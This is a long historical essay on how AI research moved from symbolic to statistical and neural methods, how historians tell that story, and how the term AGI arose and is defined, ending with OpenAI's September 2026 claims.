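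If Pierce was right about what transcription requires, however, a low enough error rate would have been evidence of intelligence. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989) similarly argued that transcription might be impossible without some ability to understand the message. By the end of the 1990s, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was turning continuous speech into usable text on home computers. Either it understood English or useful transcription needed less understanding than Pierce had thought. The second explanation is far more plausible, and many people concluded something similar about chess after Deep Blue. But speech researchers hadn't based their claim of progress on whether programs understood language.

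Liberman recalls that many researchers disliked the frequent tests at first and felt they were back in kindergarten. He credits the method with making it easier for newcomers to join and with giving funders proof of gradual progress in years without a very successful product. He thinks speech recognition and translation became workable through many small improvements, without a major breakthrough. Liberman helped build this system of shared data, so he isn't a detached witness. But small improvements could accumulate with shared scores, because a laboratory could see that someone else's idea had slightly reduced errors and adopt it.

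### The shift in language research

In 1987 the IBM group applied its formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the computer looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F given E) × P(E), as though the French speaker had thought of an English sentence and the computer had to recover it. The group estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. When the group submitted its first results to Coling, a conference on computational linguistics, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science".

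Coling nevertheless published a paper by the group in 1988, *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. In a 2008 study, *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning picked it out as one of ten papers from 1988 that were early examples of the new methods. They analysed about 12,500 papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group. They labelled one group, which included "model", "probability" and "corpus", as probabilistic models.

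In the archive Hall and colleagues studied, the share of work on statistical methods began to rise around 1988. The combined share of topics about meaning fell steeply from 1978 to 2001 and then levelled off. Research on dialogue moved from theories of speakers' plans towards working systems. Six of the ten papers on statistical methods from 1988 were about speech or came from people who had published on it before, so Hall and colleagues conclude that speech researchers were an important route by which statistics reached the rest of the field. Their graphs show shares of a growing literature, so the falling share for meaning doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people worked on it. But the fall is consistent with researchers increasingly giving programs credit for results that didn't require a theory of meaning.

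Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, traced people rather than topics, following about 11,000 authors through the archive from 1980 to 2008. They grouped the years by which pairs of topics shared authors. One of the four periods they found, 1989 to 1994, coincided with a series of government evaluations. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs read reports and filled in forms about the events described, and only teams that took the test could attend. In the Air Travel Information System task, programs answered spoken questions about flights and fares.

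Authors were more likely to keep publishing in the field during those years. Anderson and colleagues divided the number of authors who published in both of two neighbouring three-year periods by the number who published in either. This share rose during the evaluations and fell afterwards, but stayed above its earlier level. Of the 50 most productive authors who first appeared in 1989, half were speech researchers, and 16 of those 25 stopped publishing in the archive once the evaluations ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving into work on written language.

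The paper concludes that the evaluations caused the influx of speech researchers and helped lead the field to probabilistic methods. The timing supports this, but the archive exaggerates the influx. It includes the proceedings of DARPA's own speech and language workshops, which ran from 1989 to 1994, and Hall and colleagues found that the burst of speech papers matched those years exactly. Some people entered and left the archive only because a workshop began and ended. The nine who changed subject are better evidence of a lasting effect, as is the experience of Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammar. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, he says he was sure in 1984 that Jelinek's approach could not be useful, but came to appreciate it after meeting him repeatedly at DARPA and ACL events.

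### Rational agents instead of human-like thinkers

Probability also changed research on reasoning, which had been the centre of symbolic AI. Early programs used logic, in which a statement is either true or false. Some expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, gave a degree of confidence with each conclusion but calculated it by arbitrary methods. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced these methods with Bayesian networks, which use probability. He set them out in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

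A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly, often from causes to effects. Each variable needs only a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it, and multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete situation. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 30% of nights regardless of rain, and the grass is wet in the morning if either has happened. The grass is wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of mornings. Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 20% to 0.20/0.44, or about 45%. Learning that the sprinkler was on returns it to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. A rule that adds confidence in rain whenever the grass is wet would miss that last step.

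Researchers could judge a program that reasoned with probabilities by whether its beliefs followed correctly from the evidence, even if people would have reasoned differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted probability within a few years. Judea Pearl expected human experts to supply the links between variables, rather than leaving everything to data, so that a program could show which links led to its conclusion. He has since criticised newer methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

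Russell and Peter Norvig carried the change into teaching with *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which quickly became the standard textbook. They sorted definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or action, and by whether they measure a machine against people or against an ideal of rationality. Their own choice was rational action. They organised the book around agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. An ideal agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

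expected value of *a* = Σ P(outcome given *a* and the evidence) × U(outcome)

U(outcome) is a number for how good each outcome is, and the sum covers all the outcomes that might follow. A machine in Turing's game had to add slowly and make mistakes to pass as a person, but by Russell and Norvig's standard, quick and correct addition is better if the task calls for it. They compared AI with aircraft design, in which engineers succeeded after they stopped copying birds.

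This standard still requires somebody to decide what counts as a good outcome. It is also a poor measure of breadth, since an agent can act perfectly rationally in a very small world. Russell and Norvig accepted even a thermostat as an agent, though they put it in the lowest of four classes. Their ranking kept part of the older idea of a ladder of intelligence, but it ranked agents by how they choose their actions and didn't require them to think like people.

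### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The best-known result of the common task method came from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest in recognising photographs. Each team received the same training photographs, with labels from 1,000 categories. A system made five guesses for every test photograph and was counted wrong only if none of them matched the correct label. ImageNet describes the purpose as evaluating how well programs label photographs, which limits the claim to a single task.

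In the official results (ImageNet, 2012), the winning team, SuperVision, had an error rate of 15.3% when it trained on extra photographs and 16.4% when it used only those supplied. Accounts of the contest use both figures. The best entry from any other team had an error rate of 26.2%, so with only the supplied photographs, SuperVision made about 37% fewer errors than its nearest rival. The next three teams were within one percentage point of each other, which makes the lead more striking.

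SuperVision consisted of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Their system, later known as AlexNet, was a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters, which they trained for about a week on two graphics processors. Its leading rivals also used statistical methods rather than symbolic ones. They described each photograph with features that researchers had designed, such as measures of local shape and colour, then trained a classifier on those descriptions. AlexNet learned its own features from the raw pixels. As at IBM, a program did better when researchers left more to the data. Richard Sutton later made this pattern into a general rule in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

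The result was also hard to dismiss because the network was tested against the best established methods on the same photographs, under the same scoring rule. Neural networks had been unfashionable for years, and an argument about how closely they resembled brains would probably not have changed many minds. SuperVision also came first at marking where an object was, with an error rate of 33.5%, but it had no entry in the results for the part of the contest that involved telling apart similar categories, such as breeds of dog.

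### Prediction and understanding

The linguist Noam Chomsky had attacked statistical models of language since the 1950s. At an MIT symposium in 2011, he said that work on them defined success as "approximating unanalyzed data", a notion he considered new in the history of science. He thought a science of language should explain why language is the way it is. In his view, a program that predicts the next word well may explain nothing about how people speak, since people don't choose their words by consulting a table of probabilities.

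Norvig's detailed reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, disputes several of Chomsky's arguments, including one from 1957. Chomsky had argued that because neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, a statistical model must treat them alike, although only the first is grammatical. But smoothing, the mixing of simpler counts that IBM used, lets a model assign different probabilities to sentences that nobody has seen. Fernando Pereira trained a model on newspaper text and found that it rated the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Norvig tried a cruder model on books published before 1955 and got a ratio of about 10,000.

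Norvig accepted another of Chomsky's examples. English speakers say "she never, ever, ever fiddles", with an "s" on the verb, however many times they repeat "ever". A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't connect the verb to "she" if there are enough repetitions. Trigram models have this flaw, but Norvig pointed out that probabilistic models with tree structures don't.

The disagreement about explanation is harder to settle. Norvig agreed that a person can't understand a model with billions of parameters by reading the parameters, but said that researchers can learn from where the model succeeds and fails. He also showed that a neat rule may be wrong. In a trillion words, "I before E" gives the right order about 79% of the time, while the fuller rule, "I before E except after C", is right only about 75% of the time. A more complex statistical model would spell much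 better, but he conceded that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works.

Another of Norvig's examples shows what a test score can miss. If every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands once with every other, *n* justices make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. A table of the answers for zero to nine justices would get the same perfect score as the formula on any test limited to those numbers. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no answer. Some of what Chomsky means by understanding can therefore be measured by testing a system on cases unlike those it learned from. An ordinary common task does little such testing, because its training and test material usually come from the same source.

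Chomsky's objection has little force against speech recognition as engineering, since a useful transcript doesn't have to explain how people talk. It has more force against Norvig's further claim that trained probabilistic models describe human language better than rules without probabilities do. Norvig's best evidence comes from human judgements. People are often unsure whether a phrase is grammatical, and probabilities can represent degrees of acceptability. A low word error rate alone would not support the claim, because a machine and a person can arrive at the same words in different ways.

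### What the scores left out

In *The Changing Science of Machine Learning* (2011), Pat Langley, the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, worried that his field had dropped many of its early questions. He recalled that early researchers had studied learning in problem solving, planning and language, often with human learning in mind, and had wanted programs to express what they learned in a form people could read. Over 25 years, the field had concentrated on classification (sorting examples into categories) and regression (predicting a number), which are both easy to score on shared datasets. Langley had himself urged researchers to run more experiments, so he was objecting to the narrow range of tasks rather than to measurement.

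One reply is that classification, though a narrow task, turned out to be a good place to develop general techniques, which then spread widely. Bell Laboratories used neural networks to read handwritten digits in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2009, according to Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech transcription system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest. But this reply doesn't address Langley's point about readable knowledge. Nobody can match the weights in such a network to particular pieces of knowledge, as people could with the rules of an expert system, and a contest that scores only answers gives teams no reason to try.

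Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues objected to the conclusions people drew from benchmark scores. Their paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything, and finds rooms of assorted objects and a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers had similarly treated ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tests, as if a limited collection of tasks could stand for vision or language in general. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They recommended that researchers make narrower claims for benchmarks and also use other methods, such as studying a system's errors.

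ImageNet's organisers set out only to evaluate the labelling of photographs, though some people read more into the results. AlexNet's score is good evidence that it labelled photographs better than earlier programs. The techniques behind it proved useful far beyond that task, and engineers could train other neural networks to transcribe speech, but AlexNet itself could not. To show that a machine can see in a broader sense, researchers would have to test other things that people use sight for, such as judging distances or noticing that a pile of plates is about to fall.

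## How do historians tell this story, and where do they disagree?

Insiders wrote the best-known histories of AI, which describe booms followed by "winters", when money and confidence ran out. Pamela McCorduck interviewed the field's founders for *Machines Who Think* (1979). Nils Nilsson and Michael Wooldridge, both AI researchers, wrote later histories. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts that Wooldridge told a colleague he would tell the story through the field's failed ideas, and she warned him the book would be very long.

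Haigh observes that Nilsson and Wooldridge arrange their histories around changes in government funding. They had some reason to, because early AI needed expensive computers and produced little that anyone could sell, so it depended on a few sponsors. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that ARPA and the US Air Force granted for AI research between 1964 and 1974. A change in one agency's funding decisions therefore affected the most famous laboratories immediately.

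Historians usually date the AI winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The second is well supported. Companies that sold expert systems collapsed, grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. The case for the first rests largely on Lighthill's 1973 report and on tighter funding at ARPA. But in 1973 Congress, fearing that the military had too much influence over universities, restricted ARPA to funding work with a direct military use. Cuts that followed from this law reveal little about the quality of AI programs.

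### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh looked for signs of a general slump in the 1970s and found growth. SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Its membership grew by roughly 23% a year in what should have been the worst years of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before them. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s in Google's Ngram viewer, which charts how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of books.

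In an interview written up by the podcast network TWiT, Haigh says that people began to talk of an "AI winter" only in the mid-1980s, when funding was at a record high and they feared it wouldn't last. Early panel discussions of the danger didn't mention a previous winter. In the 1990s, accounts, especially from MIT insiders, began to describe the late 1970s as a time of general retrenchment.

Membership figures show how many people cared enough about AI to join a society. They count a curious programmer the same as the head of a laboratory, and they can rise while grants fall. Word counts are an even worse guide to funding. A book attacking AI raises the count as much as a book praising it, and the counts stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was funding AI generously. Haigh accepts that the big laboratories may have suffered. People from those laboratories gave the keynote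 speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why their shortage of money came to be described as a winter for the whole field.

His membership figures are enough to rule out a general collapse of interest in AI, but measuring how much money the field lost in the 1970s would require adding up the grants. Neither kind of history measures whether programs improved. Accounts of AI winters compare the field with what its founders had promised, while membership figures track its growth as a profession.

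### A name with changing contents

Haigh also doubts that these histories have a single subject. On the page for his *AI History Project*, he writes that there is "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s. He finds continuity instead in the promise that machines are about to change everything. He therefore treats AI as a brand that its owners can attach to one product after another. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the name was a marketing term from the beginning. It tied together the varied problems in the Dartmouth proposal and separated them from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control led by Norbert Wiener.

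The best evidence for this account is recent. For years, neural-network researchers called their work machine learning or deep learning. Wooldridge thought many of them would be irritated to hear it called AI, a name they associated with failure. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, says his view was already out of date when his book appeared in 2021, because the same researchers were calling their work AI again. Haigh explains the change by saying that everybody knows artificial intelligence from films and novels, whereas "large language model" sounds technical. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how the researchers or their employers chose the name.

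Haigh admits that from the 1960s to the 1980s AI was an ordinary branch of computer science as well as a brand, with its own journals, textbooks and laboratory exercises. A university subject is harder to change quickly than a brand, which can be applied to anything. The claim that the name covers unrelated techniques also fits the 1990s better than 2026, when one large language model can translate a letter, write a program and control a robot. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, also argues that the term means much more than it used to.

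Haigh is turning his columns into a short book for MIT Press. He first announced it as *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, but his biographical page at ZKM, an arts centre in Karlsruhe, lists it as forthcoming under the title *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*. The book did not appear to be out by early December 2026.

### What citations show

Cardon and colleagues wanted to trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and "connectionism", the usual name for research on neural networks. They interviewed French computer scientists but built their chronology from publication records. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers and their references, and made three collections.

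| Collection | Publications | Examples of search terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 27,656 | "artificial intelligence" (the only term) |
| Symbolic | 65,522 | "expert system", "theorem prover", "minimax", "Lisp" |
| Connectionist | 106,278 | "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "deep learning" |

They mapped the 100 authors cited most often in the AI collection, linking those who were often cited together in the same papers. A program then looked for groups with many links inside them and few to outsiders, and found two. One included McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell. The other included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and David Rumelhart, who worked on neural networks, and Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who are better known for other statistical methods.

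The co-citation map puts Hubert Dreyfus on the same side as Newell and Simon, though he spent years attacking them. Co-citation groups people whom later authors discuss together, whether or not they agreed. The map is good evidence that there were two separate conversations, but it doesn't show what each researcher believed.

Cardon and colleagues used the other two collections to build a timeline from 1935 to 2005. For each period, they divided the number of cited connectionist publications by the number of cited symbolic ones. Connectionist work led in the early years of cybernetics. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work retook the lead in the mid-1990s.

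Nobody wrote about perceptrons in 1935, so this curve's early figures must come from old works that later papers cite. For example, papers on deep learning still cite the 1943 article by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that introduced the mathematical neuron. Some of the early lead may therefore reflect whom modern researchers regard as their predecessors.

The search terms matter even more. The connectionist list contains nothing about hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks or support vector machines, which were among the most important statistical methods of the 1980s and 1990s. The curve therefore compares symbolic AI with neural networks and leaves out most of the statistical work that IBM and Judea Pearl did. On the symbolic side, "minimax" also picks up papers by statisticians, who use the word for a way of choosing estimates, and "Lisp" could pick up papers on speech disorders.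 In the 1990s companies renamed expert systems "business logic", as Communications of the ACM notes. The term "expert system" therefore misses later programs of the same kind, and some of the fall in symbolic AI was a change of vocabulary.

Haigh, following the journalist Cade Metz, considers neural networks marginal until the 2010s, while in the timeline based on citation data they are ahead some fifteen years earlier. The difference may arise because the data come from Web of Science, which covers all the sciences. A hydrologist who used an artificial neural network to predict floods in 1998 would add to the connectionist total without influencing AI laboratories.

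Cardon and colleagues describe the change as one from "hypothetical-deductive" to "inductive" machines. A hypothetical-deductive machine receives data and a program people have written, and works out the answers. An inductive machine receives data and the right answers for many examples, and produces the program.

They think the second kind depends on people as well as data. Somebody had to design the network, collect and label the examples, and persuade colleagues to accept a result that nobody could explain. Some important systems also don't fit neatly into either kind. In one of Pearl's networks, a human expert may draw the links while a program estimates the probabilities from data. Nor did the two kinds follow each other neatly in time. In *Q&A*, Zewe (2026) interviewed the historian Benjamin Lindquist for MIT, who has studied how early AI models that imitated human creativity used randomness.

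### Research outside AI

Other historians have studied people the usual story leaves out because they didn't call their work AI. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, Mendon-Plasek (2020) traces today's machine learning to pattern recognition, a field in which researchers tried to make machines sort messy inputs. In 1955, at a conference session on learning machines, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen discussed how a machine might tell a printed A from a printed O. It would try sequences of operations on the images and keep the sequences that gave different results for the two letters. They defined an A as whatever gave the same result as the images people had labelled A, rather than by its likeness to an ideal A.

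Allen Newell spoke about chess at the same session. The chairman, Willis Ware, compared the letter problem to a child learning to read, and chess to a grown man coping with the complications of his life. So the two approaches already existed side by side a year before the Dartmouth meeting, and learning from examples did not arrive later to replace an older method.

In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) adds that before the 1980s these researchers rarely defended a program by its percentage of correct answers, because their data and methods varied too much for such figures to be comparable. They cared more about whether a program could handle unforeseen cases, and some hoped it would come up with new scientific ideas. His detailed cases date from 1950 to 1953, so they are weak evidence for a claim about three decades. But they show that a preference for learning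 from data didn't automatically produce contests and league tables, which DARPA had to organise.

In *Divination Engines*, Xiaochang Li (2026) explains how that happened in language research, from telephone engineering to text mining. ARPA ran its 1970s speech project as AI research, whereas IBM did not consider the work of Jelinek's group AI. According to Green's (2026) review of the book, Li argues that IBM adopted methods that needed huge amounts of text before the text existed, because the company wanted customers to need bigger computers. She also argues that statistical programs gained from DARPA's contests because they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively".

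Mendon-Plasek (2022) goes further in *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995*, concluding that machine learning took over much of AI around 1990 because researchers' values had changed, not because it performed better. This is hard to accept for speech, where the statistical programs led to dictation software that people could use at home. Li's version is easier to defend, since Li accepts that these programs did well and adds that the tests suited them. Performance and values are also hard to separate, because a lower error rate only counts as better performance once people have agreed that errors are what matters.

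Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, finds the same change of values in statistics. Breiman wrote in 2001 that his profession had two cultures. Most statisticians assumed a model of how nature had produced their data, while a minority treated that process as unknown and looked for whatever predicted best. Breiman had come to the minority view as a consultant, trying to forecast pollution in Los Angeles. Vapnik made a similar distinction between realists, who want the law behind the data, and instrumentalists, who want a function that works.

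Jones reports that by the late 1960s most pattern-recognition researchers didn't care whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified things correctly. He thinks statisticians later made opaque programs respectable by combining many models into one predictor that nobody could interpret. One such combination won the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings in 2009, three years before the ImageNet result. Jones relies heavily on manifestos, prefaces and retrospective essays, which are excellent evidence of what leading figures wanted but weaker evidence of how ordinary researchers chose their methods.

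### Money and power

Some historians think the quarrel over methods distracts from who paid for the work and why. Johnnie Penn objects to the phrase "good old-fashioned AI", a common nickname for symbolic AI, because it makes research with military origins sound apolitical. Katz (2020) goes further in *Artificial Whiteness*. According to Haigh's summary, Katz sees the technical breaks in AI's history as a distraction from the field's constant service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism.

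The funding records give Katz some support, because the sponsors changed much less than the methods did. The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network that recognised images, and ARPA paid for symbolic AI at MIT. In the early 1960s the Army had engineers at Philco, a division of Ford, use statistics to find features in photographs. DARPA later ran the contests in speech recognition.

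Haigh replies that this was true of American science in general. Military agencies provided about 80% of federal research money in the 1950s, and AI received a small part of it. He regards the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who spent Cold War money on their own obsessions. Projects with the same sponsor don't necessarily have the same purpose, and a program that proves theorems in logic has little obvious military use. But a sponsor can influence a field without telling anyone what to think, by deciding which results deserve more money, as DARPA did with its contests.

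### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. His short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) draws a lesson from the history of AI research. Sutton starts from the fact that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a program get a quick, satisfying improvement, but then progress slows. Eventually a general method that can use much more computing power overtakes them. He names two such methods, learning and search, which tries out many possibilities. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should stop building their knowledge into programs and instead build programs that can discover things for themselves.

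The history only partly supports Sutton's lesson. He presents ARPA's speech project as a victory for statistical methods over human knowledge. The project's most successful program, Harpy, searched one large network of possible sentences, an approach borrowed from an earlier statistical program. But people wrote the network's grammar and pronunciations by hand, so Harpy is evidence for Sutton's view of search and against his view of learning. IBM's work fits his lesson better, though the company had a commercial reason to favour heavy computation.

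The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days. He noted that the networks that succeeded with photographs were convolutional, so people had built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. People also design the networks and prepare the data, so in his view human ingenuity had shifted to those tasks. He added that huge networks use a lot of energy. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that learning from scratch works best when data are unlimited, as in Go, where a program can keep producing data by playing itself. In fields with little data, he argued, people still need to supply a model of how the world works.

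Sutton had already accepted convolution in his essay as one of the few general assumptions worth keeping, so Brooks refutes only the extreme version of the lesson, in which human knowledge contributes nothing. Welling's limit is more serious, because all of Sutton's examples come from tasks with plenty of data and a clear score. The lesson also gives no date by which general methods should win, so whenever a method that relies heavily on human knowledge is ahead, a supporter can say that computers aren't yet cheap enough.

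### One field or two?

"Symbolic gave way to statistical" could mean that AI researchers changed their minds or that a different group took over the name "AI". For neural networks, the second is closer to the truth. Neural networks were on the agenda at Dartmouth, and Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as Minsky or Newell. Then, in 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights.

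Their best-known example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, where each *x* is 1 for on and 0 for off. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding another layer solves the problem, but researchers had no widely accepted way to train one until the 1980s.

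By then AI textbooks had dropped neural networks altogether. Their revival took place mostly outside the leading AI laboratories, among psychologists, engineers and physicists. McCarthy had chosen the term "artificial intelligence" partly to distance himself from Wiener, but the computer scientist Michael Jordan, whom Cardon and colleagues quote, said that Wiener's programme had won "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

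In research on reasoning, people did change their minds. Pearl was an expert on heuristic search, a standard symbolic technique, before he turned to probability, and leading researchers from the logical camp followed him. In language research, speech engineers moved in, but some linguists already in the field also changed their minds. There were always people who belonged to both sides. Minsky had built a neural network as a student, and Hinton had trained in AI at Edinburgh. In *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, van Trijp describes the field as a web of research threads that fade, recombine and come back, which fits these careers better than a succession of two schools.

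Many of the people who brought statistics into AI had never promised a human-like mind, so their silence about one doesn't suggest that they had given up the idea. It would if they had talked about such minds before taking up statistics. Simon's 1957 predictions and Jelinek's error rates come from two groups that wanted different things, so comparing them can't show that either group changed its goals.

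## Has talk of human-like machine minds gone away?

Promises of human-like machines did disappear from AI textbooks for a time. Communications of the ACM reports that the books dropped Turing's test and the dream of human-like intelligence once the early predictions had become embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook listed the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. In 1983 Elaine Rich chose a definition of AI that, she wrote, avoided philosophical arguments about the meaning of "artificial" and "intelligence". But textbooks mostly show what teachers want students to expect. Some researchers outside the mainstream still hoped to build machines with the whole range of human intelligence, and by 2002 they had a new name for the idea, artificial general intelligence.

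### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper about the dangers of new military technology. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his definition, which describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that they didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle. The earliest known definition of AGI was therefore about outward performance, whereas the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" in 1980 for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind.

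Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and other researchers invented the term again. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how a group planning a book in 2001 about machines with broad abilities wanted a title that would set them apart from the chess programs and spam filters that people also called AI. The group considered "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" before Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email. Around 2005 Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the phrase first, and Legg remembers the group asking who he was.

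These researchers often talked about minds. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that their aim was "real thinking machines", and recalled that in the 1990s people thought anyone with such an aim was "a nutcase". Legg went on to found the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, and OpenAI's 2018 charter made beneficial AGI the company's mission. Communications of the ACM calls talk of AGI a revival of the early dream that AI researchers had gradually distanced themselves from. But the revival doesn't show that the textbook authors who had dropped that dream changed their minds again, because Legg and Goertzel weren't among them.

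### Work, breadth or learning

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are a poor measure of a system's breadth, because a company could make a fortune from one that did only a few jobs.

Other definitions are about the breadth of a system's cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's 2023 book *The Coming Wave* uses a much stricter definition, requiring AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that people often confuse breadth with level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow,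 while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. He and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

A third group of definitions is about how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reserves the term AGI for systems that could learn whatever people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize, which François Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI tests. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects to today's models on similar grounds, arguing that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first.

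| What the definition is about | Whom the system must match | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic work | People in most valuable jobs | Many jobs that it does worse than people |
| Cognitive breadth | A well-educated adult | One very weak ability, such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency of learning | A person learning something new | A need for far more practice or data |

A system trained on ten million tax returns might outperform most accountants and still fail the test of efficient learning, which a system that learned as quickly as a bright child might pass long before it was useful to an accountant. None of the three definitions requires a machine to feel anything or to think as people do. In these formal definitions, researchers have largely moved from describing minds to describing capabilities, though many have kept the goal of a single human-like level.

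### How researchers write about their programs

Researchers can define AI by its performance and still write about it as if it were a person. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured this habit. Their method finds a mention of a program in a sentence, hides it, and asks a language model which words would best fill the gap. It then compares the probability of pronouns for people, such as "he" and "she", with that of pronouns for things, such as "it":

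AnthroScore = log(probability of human pronouns / probability of non-human pronouns)

Suppose the sentence is "___ struggles to understand sarcasm", and the language model gives human pronouns a probability of 0.40 and non-human ones 0.10. The ratio is 4, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.4. For "We ran ___ on two processors", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.50, which gives a score of about −3.9. Because the context determines the score, the method doesn't need a list of verbs that suggest a human subject. Cheng and colleagues checked that it agreed with people's judgements of which sentences treated a program as human.

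Researchers scored about fifteen years of research papers on how much their language portrayed technology as human. The papers included roughly 600,000 in computer science and statistics, along with the ACL archive of language research. The scores rose steadily, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines about research scored higher than the papers they referred to.

This is good evidence against the claim that human-like language has gone away, but weaker evidence about what researchers believe. A writer may use "The model knows that Paris is in France" as shorthand without thinking that the model has a mind. The average can also rise simply because more researchers study language models, since verbs such as "answer" and "explain" are natural ways to describe what a program does when it produces sentences.

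A later study, *From Tools to Thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from the American public over twelve months and scored them with similar methods. The metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer over that period. Both studies ended before the models of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which suggests a single scale. The page then listed separate scores for mathematics, computer use and other abilities.

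Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI were less definite than the headlines about them. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the press briefing where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft. He now considered it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

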